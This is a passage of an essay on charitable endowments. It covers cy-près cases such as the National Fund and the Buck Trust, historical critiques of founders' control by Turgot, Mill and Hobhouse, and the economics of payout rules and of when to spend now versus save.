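England allows cy-près on wider grounds. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, a court can redirect a gift if its purpose has been achieved, needs only part of the money, has become harmful or is now adequately provided for by someone else. If Anna left money for street lamps and the council later began paying for them, an English court could redirect her gift even though the trustees could still buy lamps. The broadest ground applies when a purpose is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the property, given the spirit of the gift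 and current social and economic conditions.

Judges moved in this direction before Parliament did. In 1643, Lady Campden left money to buy land worth £10 a year, half for the poor of Kensington and half to apprentice poor boys. By 1881 Kensington had grown from a village into a wealthy part of London, and the income was more than £2,000. The charity commissioners wanted to spend it on hospitals, scholarships and evening classes, among other things. Some parishioners complained that this took money from the poor and gave it to education. The Court of Appeal approved the plan, and one judge said sticking to the letter of the gift would defeat its spirit. Parliament widened the grounds for cy-près in 1960, and in 2006 it told courts to consider present conditions as well as the spirit of the gift.

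Once a purpose has failed, the court must weigh the spirit of the gift, the desirability of a similar purpose and the need for one that is suitable and effective today. The act does not rank these considerations, and they can conflict, as they did in the case of a fund meant to pay off Britain's national debt.

In 1928, a retired banker named Gaspard Farrer anonymously gave £500,000 to start the National Fund. The trustee was to reinvest the income until the fund could pay off the whole national debt, and Parliament had passed a special law to allow this. Farrer hoped the growing fund would persuade other rich people to contribute, and a few did. By July 2020 the fund had grown to £512 million, but the debt had grown from £7.6 billion to about £2 trillion. The fund was then equal to 0.026 percent of the debt, up from 0.007 percent at the start.

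In 2018, the attorney general asked the court to redirect the fund. Farrer's heirs claimed the money, but a High Court judge rejected their claim in 2020, according to *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers Serle Court. The judge also had to decide whether the instruction to wait was part of the fund's purpose or only administrative. If it was administrative, the purpose was to reduce the debt, which was still possible. He held that waiting was part of the purpose, because Farrer had wanted to pay off the whole debt. There was almost no chance of that, so the purpose had failed.

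The trustee wanted a charity free to support good causes throughout the United Kingdom. The attorney general wanted to put the money, by then about £600 million, toward the debt at once. An economist calculated that this would save the government about £5.6 million a year in interest, or £1.19 for each primary school pupil. The debt was due to rise by £183 billion that year, so the gift would cover a little more than one day's increase.

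The judge chose the attorney general's plan, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2023. Lewison acknowledged that the effect on the debt would be negligible and that the trustee had a strong argument about effectiveness. But he said the court had to find an appropriate purpose for this particular fund, not the best use of £600 million. Farrer had allowed the trustee, in a national emergency, to pay off part of the debt early, so the attorney general's plan at least used the money in a way he had contemplated. The English test therefore makes it easier to reopen a purpose, but does not require judges to choose the most useful replacement.

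### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975. Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998), in *The San Francisco Foundation*, put her bequest at $7.6 million. The money was for the care of the needy in Marin County and for other charitable, religious or educational work there. Most of it was in shares of Belridge Oil, a small private company. The shares were hard to value, and Dale (1987) reports that the tax authorities eventually allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million for them. Shell bought Belridge in 1979. The trust received $260 million for its 7 percent stake, according to Time's *Charity Down and Out in Marin County*.

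Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, saw much greater need in neighboring counties, and in 1984 it asked a court to let it spend outside Marin. The foundation argued that Buck would not have confined her generosity to an affluent county if she had known how much the trust would be worth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*. Charities from the rest of the Bay Area joined the foundation, and Marin County and several local charities opposed it.

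The foundation had a difficult case under the traditional rule. Marin had some poor residents, and the will allowed educational and religious spending, so the purpose was not impossible to carry out. The foundation's argument was really about waste, which the Uniform Trust Code did not add as a ground for cy-près until 2000. The foundation also had a contractual "variance power" to change restrictions, but John Cook testified that he would never have recommended the foundation to Buck as trustee if he had known of that power.

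The case ended in 1986 with a settlement in which the foundation gave up the trust, by then worth $420 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust* reported that the foundation received more than $6 million for legal fees and the cost of the transition. Its replacement, the Marin Community Foundation, opened in January 1987. The judge then considered 21 proposals for major projects, and the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* reported that he would look for those most likely to benefit "all humankind". Research or education paid for in Marin could help people elsewhere, but this was much more limited than letting the foundation spend the money in poorer counties.

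### The Stieglitz collection at Fisk University

In 1949, the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 paintings and photographs to Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville. Most had belonged to her late husband, the photographer Alfred Stieglitz. Leslie reads O'Keeffe's choice of Fisk as a statement against segregation, because the art would hang where both Black and white visitors were welcome. O'Keeffe required Fisk to display the works together and never sell any of them. She also specified that the gallery walls be white or another very light color of her choosing.

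More than 50 years later, Fisk was nearly insolvent and could not afford to look after the art. It asked a court for permission to sell two paintings, including O'Keeffe's own *Radiator Building*. The Georgia O'Keeffe Museum in New Mexico, which had inherited the rest of her estate, intervened to stop the sale. It then agreed to drop its objection to one sale if Fisk sold it *Radiator Building* for $7.5 million, which Leslie considers a steep discount. Tennessee's attorney general also intervened. In 2009, an appeals court rejected a claim that O'Keeffe had no general charitable intent and that the failed gift should therefore return to her estate.

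After six years of litigation, the court let Fisk sell a half share in the collection to the Crystal Bridges Museum in Arkansas for $30 million. Fisk would exhibit the art for six months of each year. The sale broke O'Keeffe's ban, but it kept the collection together and gave Fisk enough money to survive and care for the works.

It's hard to say whether O'Keeffe would have approved. She wanted to help Fisk, honor Stieglitz, keep the art together and show it in the South, but she left no instructions about which mattered most. A judge trying to follow her wishes could have defended several outcomes.

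### The founder's wishes or the public's needs

Leslie sees this as a reason to stop treating the founder's intent as paramount. Judges have to guess how a founder would have responded to events she never imagined, while charities spend their money on lawyers. The Fisk dispute was not unusual. The heirs of Charles and Marie Robertson sued Princeton over the use of a $35 million gift for training graduate students, and the parties spent more than $80 million in legal fees over six years before settling. Leslie suggests a time limit on restrictions, after which a charity could respond to present needs.

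Defenders of the founder answer that it was her money and that she might not have given it on other terms. In the National Fund case, Lewison repeated an earlier judge's concern that people will give less if they expect courts to override their wishes. This is plausible, but he cited no evidence about how donors behave. Leslie accepts that a time limit might discourage some gifts. She proposes to offset this by letting donors and their heirs enforce the restrictions until the limit expires, which most cannot do now.

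Lopez thinks section 413 already favors the public interest too much. He would have courts presume that a founder cared only about the purpose she named, unless somebody proves otherwise. He expects courts would then refuse cy-près more often, but argues that more charities would benefit overall and that a clearer rule would reduce legal costs. The benefit to charities isn't obvious, because a refusal can send the money to heirs, who can keep it.

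A stronger argument for following the founder's wishes is that public benefit depends on who is judging it. The king who redirected the money in *Da Costa* presumably believed that teaching Christianity to foundlings was good for them and for the country. A judge with the same freedom could close a small museum to fund a hospital, and her successor could do the reverse. Supporters of present benefit can reply that the law need not give judges that much freedom. Eldon turned a leper hospital into an infirmary, which still cared for the sick. Lady Campden's money still went mostly to poor people in Kensington.

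The two approaches usually agree when a purpose has become impossible, and differ when it is still possible but would achieve very little. Following the founder's wishes may still not achieve what he wanted. Farrer hoped to free his country from debt and inspire others to join him. After the money had been saved for more than 90 years, the court chose a use that would pay for about 29 hours of the country's new borrowing.

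## Control by dead founders and the devices that limit it

Courts use cy-près to repair terms that have failed, but some critics have argued that founders should never have had the power to set permanent terms. English courts once strictly protected that power. In 1859 Sir John Romilly, one of the country's most senior judges, said that his court would not modernize even a charitable trust of the "most useless description", according to History Today's *Good for Nothing*.

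The best-known attacks on control by dead founders came from the French economist Turgot in 1757, the philosopher John Stuart Mill in 1833 and 1869, and the English lawyer Arthur Hobhouse, who published his lectures as a book in 1880. All three thought the living should eventually be able to override a founder's terms, but they disagreed about how long those terms should be protected first.

### Turgot's case against foundations

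Turgot, who later ran France's finances, wrote the article "Fondation" for the *Encyclopédie*. An English version appears in Diderot's *Encyclopedic Liberty*. Louis XV had restricted new foundations in 1749, and Turgot wanted to discourage them altogether.

Turgot began by arguing that founders know too little to do lasting good. They would have to understand what causes a social problem and foresee all the side effects of their remedy, which he doubted even a genius could do. He therefore expected most permanent foundations to do unintended harm. His example was the asylum for repentant women, which admitted only those who could prove they had led a debauched life. The rule stopped managers from diverting the money to others, but the asylum did nothing about the reasons women ended up there. He also blamed free food at convent gates for the poverty of Spain and parts of Italy. That evidence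 is weak, because convents may have fed more people where more people were already poor.

Turgot next argued that a foundation works only if the people who run it care about its purpose, but that their enthusiasm fades with habit and a guaranteed income removes the need to earn it. Inspectors, he thought, grow idle too, or take a share of the spoils. He concluded that nearly all old foundations drift away from their purpose, and described hospitals that cut beds when inflation reduced their income but went on supporting their chaplains. But his argument applies to any permanent institution, including the state that he wanted to put in charge.

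Even if the founder was wise and her custodians stayed diligent, society's needs would change while her terms stayed the same, so the foundation would eventually become useless or harmful. Europe was full of leper hospitals long after leprosy had become rare. Turgot thought such places survived because some people lived off them and because officials put off the trouble of closing them.

Turgot concluded that the government could redirect old foundations or, better still, abolish them. If every person who ever lived had kept a tombstone, he wrote, farmers would have had to knock the stones down to find land to plow. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs*, a paper on his article, explains that public utility was his only test and stresses his complaint that foundations locked up capital that others could have invested productively.

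Turgot preferred voluntary associations for local and temporary needs. The people of Bayeux had formed one that found work for beggars who could work and gave alms to the rest. Subscribers to such a group can watch how it spends their money and stop paying if they disapprove. This safeguard works well while a cause is popular, but a cause with few living supporters would get little or nothing.

### Mill's fixed term

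Mill wrote *Corporation and Church Property* (1833) when Parliament was considering what it could do with the property of the Church of England. He argued that a founder should have absolute control during his life and for as long afterward as a prudent person could foresee, but no longer. He reasoned that nobody can judge the needs of a distant century, that taking property from a man who died 600 years ago robs no one, and that a reasonable donor would want people to adopt a better method once they found it.

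He also called the law inconsistent because it allowed a man to decide how schools should teach children 500 years later, but not how his descendants should divide his property 30 years later, although he might know his own family quite well.

Mill wanted to protect people already receiving support from an endowment. He thought a pensioner in an almshouse should keep her place for life, because the founder's gift to her was as binding as a signed deed. But nobody had a right to be the next pensioner, so the state could redirect the money when she died without taking anything from an identifiable person. Trustees had no claim like the current pensioner's, because they held the funds only to do a job.

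By 1869 Mill thought this argument had largely succeeded, and he worried more about reformers who went too far. One of them, Joshua Fitch, wanted to ban giving money to public causes except through a publicly controlled body. Mill replied in "Endowments", an essay reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*. He argued that society improves by trying different things, and that majorities rarely pay for experiments they find ridiculous. He concluded that private founders should be free to start such experiments, and that the law should protect each one until it has had time to succeed or fail.

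Mill suggested a term of perhaps 50 or 100 years, after which the state could change the purpose entirely. The new purpose would have to be lasting, so that a government short of cash could not spend the fund on its ordinary bills. During the term, the state could intervene only to prevent a clear public harm, and then as little as possible. For example, if a founder's handouts were demoralizing a neighborhood, the state could spend the money on a school for the same people's children.

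### Hobhouse's reply to Mill

Hobhouse gave up a successful practice as a barrister to become a charity commissioner, and saw many odd bequests in both jobs. In the lectures that became *The Dead Hand* (1880), he agreed with Mill that founders' control should expire and that the state should stop harmful gifts at once. But he thought 50 or 100 years was far too long for that control to last when the gift was made by will.

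He argued that a living person who pays for an eccentric scheme gives up money she could have enjoyed, and risks failure and ridicule. She probably won't do it unless she believes in the scheme. Someone who leaves the same money in a will risks nothing, so his choice of scheme is poor evidence that it deserves a trial.

Hobhouse cited Thomas Nash, who left £50 a year to the bell-ringers of Bath Abbey. They were to ring muffled, doleful changes for 12 hours on every anniversary of his wedding, and merry peals on the anniversary of his death to celebrate his escape from "domestic tyranny and wretchedness". Hobhouse also cited the lord of the manor of Barton, who in 1807 founded a school for 40 poor children. All of them were to learn to read, but only those he approved of could learn writing or arithmetic.

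Hobhouse also challenged Mill to name one valuable public experiment in the previous 250 years that had depended on a bequest. Mill had cited Cornell University, but its founder was still alive, so the example supports Hobhouse's argument better than Mill's. Still, a bequest that leads to no discovery can be worth protecting if it pays for useful work that nobody else will support.

### Three replies from defenders of old terms

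The usual defense of lasting terms is that people give more when they can count on those terms being kept. Brody (2004), in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, explains that this is why American law honors donors' restrictions, often forever. Mill accepted part of the argument. He noted that the founders of the University of London would not have subscribed if Parliament could have spent their money as it liked.

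The Spectator, reviewing Hobhouse's book in March 1880, answered that the Reformation began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones. The historian W. K. Jordan later found that more than 80 percent of English charitable giving between 1480 and 1660 went to endowments. This shows that giving can recover after endowments are attacked, though many of the donors presumably hoped that their own terms would last. In any case, the risk of deterring donors is a reason to protect their terms for some years, not forever. Anna might refuse to endow a school if the town could spend her money on roads next year, but she would be less likely to refuse if it could do so only in 2126.

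Mill himself gave another reply, that endowments protect unpopular causes. *Da Costa*, in which the king used a Jewish founder's money to teach Christianity, shows what can happen without that protection. But the protection depends on what judges count as charity. Francis Jackson's gift for women's rights failed in Massachusetts even though he had died only a few years earlier. Permanent terms also keep protecting a cause after it has become respectable, or after nearly everyone has come to think it wrong.

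A present majority can be as mistaken as a dead founder, which is a good reason to slow it down, as Mill's fixed term does. But living people can notice their mistake and reverse it. Lam (2019) points out that we do not let the dead vote, and argues that there is no sound principled case for giving them rights over wealth. The Spectator proposed a milder change in 1894, which was to spend old bequests on whatever the founder would probably favor if he were making his will today. It said that spending money left for masses on technical education was "sheer robbery" while any religious institution still needed funds. The proposal requires people to judge what a founder would think now, which the magazine admitted is very difficult.

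### Girard College

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and banker who died in 1831, left the city a fortune to build and run a boarding school for poor, white, fatherless boys. The board that ran the school, appointed under state law, was still enforcing the racial restriction in 1954, when two Black boys were refused places. They sued, and the Pennsylvania courts upheld the refusal.

In 1957, the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. *The Cy Pres Doctrine in the United States* (Rudko, 1998) explains that the justices treated the board's refusal as an act of the state and therefore prohibited by the Fourteenth Amendment. But a Pennsylvania court then replaced the city's board with private trustees, who kept Girard's rule, and in 1958 the Supreme Court declined to intervene again.

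Civil rights campaigners picketed the school for months in 1965, and a new lawsuit followed. In 1968, a federal appeals court held that Pennsylvania was still responsible for the discrimination because its courts had appointed new trustees who could continue it. The Supreme Court refused to hear the trustees' appeal, and the first Black pupils entered the school that September, almost 137 years after Girard's death.

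Philadelphia still had white orphans, so Girard's terms could still be carried out, and the traditional test for cy-près gave a court little reason to change them. The challengers won because public officials had been involved. A trust whose founder had chosen private trustees from the start would have been much harder to challenge on that ground.

Senator Augustus Bacon left a park in Macon, Georgia, in trust for white people only. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that the park could not stay segregated. According to Rudko, the justices then let stand a decision that cy-près could not save the trust, because Bacon had no general charitable intent. The property went back to his heirs and the park closed. Brody finds that American courts are now most willing to remove racial restrictions, often willing to relax those based on sex or religion, and least willing to change geographic ones, such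 as the one in the Buck Trust.

### The Islamic waqf

Fixed terms can also protect an endowment from a ruler. The economist Timur Kuran makes this argument about the waqf, the traditional Islamic endowment, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001). To create a waqf, an owner permanently dedicated land or buildings to a stated use, such as a mosque, a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. A manager ran it according to the founder's deed, under a judge's supervision.

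Private wealth in the premodern Middle East was never safe from confiscation, but Muslims regarded waqf property as sacred, so a ruler who seized it risked looking impious. Kuran describes the waqf as a kind of bargain. The founder got more security for his property and could often appoint himself or a relative as its paid manager. In return he provided a service that the ruler would otherwise have had to pay for or leave undone. Rigid terms helped make the bargain credible, because a manager who could rewrite the deed might have diverted the income to himself or, under pressure from a ruler, to the treasury.

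The same rigidity made the waqf bad at adapting. If a caravan route moved, the endowment's income was still reserved for the inn built to serve it, and the manager could not simply use the money to pave streets. Small endowments also had difficulty pooling their funds for larger projects. Judges sometimes let managers exchange a property or lease it on new terms, but each exception created an opportunity for bribery. Kuran argues that these limits mattered more as economies and cities changed. In the 19th century, reforming governments took over many endowments and handed much of their work to new municipalities.

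Turgot would have recognized the wasted resources, but he wanted to let the state redirect or abolish foundations, which many waqf founders were trying to prevent. Their protection from the state lasted for centuries in many cases, so the rigidity was not simply a mistake.

### The variance power

A founder who fears both her own mistakes and a greedy government can build some flexibility into the gift. In 1914, the banker Frederick Goff created the Cleveland Foundation, the first community foundation, partly because he had seen that many old bequests no longer did any good. Donors gave to a common institution, and its board could redirect a gift whose original use had become outdated. Lawyers now call this authority a variance power. Under American tax rules, a community foundation is expected to have one, covering restrictions that have become unnecessary, impossible to fulfill or inconsistent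 with the community's needs.

Suppose Anna gives $100,000 to her town's community foundation to treat tuberculosis there, and the disease disappears. A trustee would have to ask a court to apply cy-près, but the foundation's board can vote to spend the money on asthma instead.

The power works poorly when the troublesome restriction is geographic. A community foundation exists to serve one area, so its board is in a weak position to decide that people elsewhere need the money more. A donor may also not know that the power exists, as Beryl Buck's adviser did not. And a board could claim a "changed need" to justify funding a program it already favors.

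### Closing dates

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought perpetual trusts were wasteful and often harmful, as Higgins notes in *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*. He required his own fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. The Rosenwald Fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South. Rosenwald died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

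The Gates Foundation has made a similar choice on a much larger scale. Its charter originally allowed it to continue for several decades after its founders died. In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that it would instead spend about $200 billion over the next 20 years and close at the end of 2045. Some of its current staff may still work there when it closes, so the loss of enthusiasm that Turgot described has less time to develop.

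A closing date does not force trustees to spend the money if they can move it elsewhere. Brody describes the Meyer Family Foundation in Illinois, which held $11 million and had to end after 50 years. Its three trustees proposed to close it by giving everything to a new foundation whose board they would dominate. The attorney general objected that this would evade the limit and might let them control the money forever. In 2003, an appeals court sided with the trustees, two to one. A founder who wants the money spent should therefore require that it go to people or charities the trustees do not control.

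The closing date may also turn out to be a bad choice. A fund for epidemics that closes in 2045 cannot respond to an outbreak in 2046, and a fund with a lot of money left in its final year may rush to spend it. Whether waiting would have done more good depends partly on investment returns.

### Amendment clauses

A founder can also write down how others may change her terms. Brody explains that a charity can follow such a procedure if the gift document sets one out. She advises charities to agree on one with donors before accepting restricted gifts. In an Iowa case she discusses, a donor named Lacy left money to a regional scouting council to make the troops in the donor's hometown of Oskaloosa outstanding. The council preferred to share money among troops according to need, so it set Oskaloosa's budget as if the gift did not exist. The state's supreme court told the council to spend the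 money as extra support for Oskaloosa's scouts or stop receiving it. An agreed clause might have let the council help poorer troops once Oskaloosa had enough.

Anna could let two-thirds of her trustees vote to change how they teach children but not whom they teach, or she could let them change everything. If she wants later trustees to be able to abandon her purpose, she should say so, or judges may strike down the change, as they did in the Wang family's case.

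The founder must also decide who votes on changes to the fund's purpose. If the trustees can change it alone, they can redirect the money to their friends. If she also requires the consent of her descendants, the courts and the town council, any one of them can block every change. Requiring two votes several years apart would at least make it harder for a temporary majority to take the fund.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

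Suppose Anna is sure that she wants to help sick children in her town, but does not know which illnesses they will have in 2080. A variance power suits her well, because the board can move the money when one disease disappears and another arrives, without reconsidering her aim. An amendment clause tied to a particular event would also work, but only if she guesses the event. A closing date would be a poor choice, because the worst illness may arrive after the money is spent.

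A variance power is less useful to a founder who doubts the aim itself, or suspects that later generations will find it wrong. It would have let Girard's trustees admit Black boys, but it would not have made them do so, and they defended his whites-only rule in court until they had no appeals left. A closing date would have limited the damage, because a school required to close after 50 years would not have been open to exclude them in 1954.

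But a fund that closes early spends everything according to the values of its own time. If Anna wants people with better values to decide how to use the money, she needs an amendment clause that covers the fund's purpose, and the people who can use it should not depend on the fund for income or owe their positions to anyone who does. Mill's proposal comes close to this, since the founder's terms expire while the fund survives. It would free later generations from Anna's mistakes, but she would have to trust whoever governs the country when her terms expire.

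## Rules for saving now and spending later

A founder who wants later generations to choose how to use her money must make sure some is left for them. Most endowments try to do this with a payout rule, which sets how much of the fund the custodian may or must spend each year. An overly generous rule shrinks the fund, while an overly strict one withholds help from people today for the sake of later people who may be much richer.

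### The sustainable payout

The economist James Tobin (1974), in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*, described the trustees of an endowed university as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". In his account, they assume the university is immortal and want to know how much it can spend each year forever. They value a scholarship in 2126 as much as one today, and they do not increase spending now in anticipation of future gifts. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, points out that Tobin described this view without clearly endorsing it.

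A fund can sustain a payout equal to its real return, which is its return after inflation. Suppose a college has $100 million and earns 7.6 percent in a year when prices rise by 3 percent. It ends the year with $107.6 million, but it needs $103 million to buy what $100 million bought before. It can therefore spend $4.6 million, or about 4.5 percent of the fund's starting value adjusted for inflation. In general, if a fund worth E earns a real return r and the custodian spends a share p, the fund keeps its real value when E(1 + r) − pE = E, so p = r. Yale reasoned this way in the 1980s, when it estimated its long-run real return at 4.5 percent and set its target payout at the same figure.

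When returns are uncertain, a custodian who spends a fund's whole average return will probably run it down. A fund that gains 20 percent one year and loses 20 percent the next has an average return of zero but ends up 4 percent smaller. In *Sustainability in a Risky World*, Campbell and Martin calculate how much a society can consume if each generation's expected welfare must not fall below that of the one before. Without sudden crashes, the sustainable rate is halfway between the return on a perfectly safe investment and the expected return on the society's wealth. If those are 4.5 and 9 percent, it can spend 6.75 percent. The remaining 2.25 percent makes its wealth grow on average, which compensates later generations for the greater risk they face. In another example, the expected return is still 9 percent, but the society faces an unavoidable 2 percent chance each year of losing half its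 wealth, and the sustainable rate falls to 5.75 percent.

In practice, custodians have to guess these numbers. Fairness between generations can also justify spending more. Princeton's trustees decided in 2015 that it required a higher payout, and raised their upper limit to 6.25 percent of the fund. TIFF's *A Cautionary Tale?* reports that the university later lowered its forecast of investment returns.

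### Smoothing the payout

A college that spent 5 percent of its fund's current value each year would have to cut that spending by a quarter whenever the fund fell by a quarter. A college can't easily make such a cut quickly, because its students are enrolled for several years and many of its professors have permanent jobs. Most institutions therefore smooth their payouts. In Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026), which covers 270 institutions, 75 percent spent a percentage of a moving average of past market values. Another 7 percent raised the previous year's spending by inflation or a set percentage, and 15 percent combined the two methods.

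Yale uses a version of the combined rule, which Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Endowment Spending Rules*, trace back to Stanford. Its general form is:

S(t) = w × S(t − 1) × (1 + inflation) + (1 − w) × p × E

Here S(t) is this year's spending, S(t − 1) is last year's, p is the target payout rate and E is the fund's market value. The weight w is between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the steadier the budget and the less closely it follows the market. Yale gives last year's spending a weight of 0.8, and Yale Daily News' *Yale's endowment, explained* puts the university's target rate at about 5.25 percent.

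Suppose a $100 million fund has been paying out $5 million a year when a crash reduces it to $75 million. Assume it then earns 5 percent a year after inflation, and count everything in today's dollars so that inflation drops out of the formula. With a target of 5 percent and no smoothing, spending falls at once to $3.75 million. With a weight of 0.8, it falls only to $4.75 million:

0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × 0.05 × $75 million = $4.75 million

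Spending then declines to $4.54 million in the second year and $4.36 million in the third. The college is spending more than the fund earns, so the fund keeps shrinking. By the tenth year, spending is below the $3.75 million a year that an immediate cut would have sustained, and it eventually settles at about $3.44 million. Unless the market recovers, smoothing protects today's students partly by leaving less for later ones.

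After a boom, spending lags behind the endowment's growth. Yale's investments returned 40.2 percent in the year to June 2021, but the university spent only 3.8 percent of its endowment the next year. According to Yale University's *Financial Report 2024–2025* (2025), that share had risen to 5.1 percent by 2025 as the budget caught up with the earlier gains.

An institution's leaders can change a payout rule of this kind. Avery and colleagues cite a study in which only half of the institutions kept the same rule for nine years. In an average year, a quarter reported changing their method or their target rate.

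### Legal minimums, prudence and Norway's rule

American law requires private foundations, but not universities, to spend at least 5 percent of their investment assets each year. This prevents foundation managers from saving indefinitely. But if a foundation's real return is only 4 percent, it loses about 1 percent of its value a year and has roughly 60 percent left after 50 years.

No law sets a minimum that universities must spend from their endowments. Under a model law from 1972, they could not spend from a gift whose value had fallen below the original donation. Most states have since replaced that limit with a duty to act prudently, which gives a board more freedom to spend from a fund after a crash. States can also adopt a clause under which spending more than 7 percent of a fund's value in a year is presumed imprudent. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015) models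 the 7 percent figure as a firm ceiling and finds that it most harms universities that value their own teaching and research highly.

Since 2001, Norway's governments have followed a political guideline to spend, on average over time, no more than the expected real return on the country's oil fund. They first estimated that return at 4 percent, then lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. For every $1 trillion in the fund, the change reduced the sustainable budget contribution from $40 billion a year to $30 billion. The guideline lets a government spend more in a recession and less in a boom, but it relies on politicians to make up the difference later. Alaska also bases its yearly draw on a percentage of its fund's past value.

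When safe interest rates fall, a custodian can accept a lower payout, as Norway did, or choose riskier investments. Campbell and Sigalov (2020), in *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending*, show that a requirement to spend sustainably pushes an investor toward more risk, so a rule meant to protect later generations can leave them with a riskier fund.

### Hansmann's question

Tobin considered how to preserve an endowment, while Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, asked why a university should have one at all. Businesses usually borrow to grow, but in the 1980s Yale owned its buildings outright and also had about $2 billion in investments.

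He rejected the usual answer, fairness between generations. Future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them takes from the poorer to help the richer. He acknowledged that a dollar might still do more good later, since endowments had earned about 4 percent a year after inflation while income per person grew by about 2 percent. But this is an argument about total benefit, not fairness. A university can also help later generations by spending now, because research and a good library last for decades.

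Hansmann was more persuaded that an endowment can help a university survive hard times and protect it from people who want to control it. In the 18th century, Harvard received 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature, which had its own views on religion. Both Harvard and Yale built endowments after losing their public funding in the early 19th century. Harvard's endowment freed it from the legislature, but Boston's business elite, who had given much of the money, came to dominate its administration.

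Yale's later behavior did not fit the idea of an endowment as a reserve for hard times. Between 1969 and 1982, its endowment lost 46 percent of its real value and its budget stagnated, yet in the 1970s its withdrawals minus new gifts averaged only 2.2 percent of the fund a year. Selling investments in a slump is unattractive, so this decade alone is weak evidence. But in the 66 years from 1920 to 1985, Yale's net withdrawals exceeded 4.5 percent of the fund only once. Hansmann suspected that trustees, who often came from business, had started to treat the size of the fund as a measure of success.

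Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) defends large endowments by arguing that research needs institutions that do not depend on markets or elections. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) suggests instead that a large fund brings prestige and that donors like to give to something permanent. Either could explain why the funds keep growing. Using tax filings from 2008 to 2022, Avery and colleagues found that the endowments of 187 well-endowed private colleges took in an average of 10.5 percent a year from investments and gifts and paid out 5.1 percent.

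### What universities do after a loss

Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested whether universities use their endowments as theory recommends. This year's market should hardly affect this year's spending if universities smooth their payouts, and they should draw more from the endowment after a loss if they treat it as insurance.

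The study covered about 200 American universities that grant doctorates, using payout data from 1993 to 2009, a period that included the technology crash and the global financial crisis. It measured each endowment gain or loss relative to the university's budget, because a bad year matters more to a university that depends heavily on its endowment. It compared public universities with other public ones, and private with private, in the same state and year, so a recession that hit all of them equally could not explain the results.

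After a loss equal to 10 percent of a university's budget, its payout rate was 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. After a gain of the same size, the payout rate hardly changed. At 69 universities where the rate required by the university's own rule could be calculated, the same loss pushed the payout rate 0.47 to 0.57 percentage points below that requirement, about a tenth of a typical 5 percent payout. Legal limits on spending from gifts that had lost value did not explain the gap.

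Losses had a significant effect on the payout rate only at universities whose endowment was within 10 percent of its value when the current president took office. The researchers call this "endowment hoarding" and suggest that presidents do not want to leave behind a smaller fund than they inherited. They did not observe anyone's motives, and only 12 percent of their observations were in that range. Still, it is hard to see why the endowment's value when a president took office should matter to students or professors.

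In the two years after a loss equal to 10 percent of the budget, a university's tenured and tenure-track faculty shrank by about 9 percent relative to similar universities, while the number of administrators did not change. A founder who worries only that her custodians will spend too much may therefore need to worry instead that they will cut spending too much after a loss.

### When waiting beats spending

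A custodian who doesn't have to spend each year has a simpler choice, to spend the money now or hold it. Suppose Anna leaves $100,000 to help sick children. Let r be the fund's yearly real return, and let h be the yearly risk that the fund disappears or that a dishonest trustee or needy government diverts it. Each year, the expected value still serving Anna's purpose is multiplied by (1 + r)(1 − h).

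Waiting also has a cost if good deeds become more expensive. Let g be the yearly rise, after inflation, in the cost of doing the same amount of good. Holding the money for another year beats spending it when:

(1 + r)(1 − h) > 1 + g

With a return of 5 percent and a risk of 1 percent, the left side is 1.05 × 0.99, or 1.0395. Anna's trustee should therefore wait if the cost of treating a sick child rises by 3 percent a year, but spend the money now if it rises by 5 percent.

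A yearly risk of 1 percent compounds too. The fund's chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 200 years is about 13 percent. After a century, Anna's $100,000 would be worth about $13 million if the fund survived and nothing if it did not, for an average of $4.8 million. A donor who wants to do the most good on average might accept those odds, but one who wants to be sure of helping somebody might not.

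Small errors in the estimates can reverse the decision to save or spend. If the return is 5 percent and costs rise by 3 percent, waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly risk of losing the fund exceeds about 1.9 percent, and nobody can measure such a risk that precisely. The risk may also increase over time, because a larger fund is more tempting to steal.

The model implies that universities should save less if they expect costs to rise, although they often cite rising costs as a reason to save more. Hansmann makes the same point about education. If teaching a student will cost more in 2050, a university that saves for 2050 gives up teaching at today's lower cost to fund teaching at the higher cost.

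Under this model, if waiting is better this year and none of the inputs ever change, waiting will be better every year, and the money will never help anyone. A founder who uses the model to justify waiting therefore needs a closing date or a reason to expect returns, risks or costs to change.

### The value of learning

The custodian may also know more later. Suppose Anna's trustee is choosing between two treatments. One does 10 units of good per dollar and the other does 2, but he cannot tell which is which. If he picks one today, he can expect 6 units per dollar. If a trial will identify the better one in ten years, he can expect 10 then, or 1.67 times as much.

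What he learns can justify waiting even when costs rise faster than the fund grows. If the fund's expected value grows by 3.95 percent a year and costs rise by 6 percent, the fund can be expected to buy only about 82 percent as much good after the ten years. But knowing the result multiplies the good each dollar does by 1.67, so he still does about 37 percent more good by waiting (0.82 × 1.67 ≈ 1.37). Once he has the result, he should spend the money promptly, because he has nothing more to learn and costs are still rising faster than the fund.

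If every donor waits for better evidence, however, nobody pays for the trial that would produce it. A trustee who wants to learn should probably spend some of the fund on research or on trying both treatments.

### Patient philanthropy

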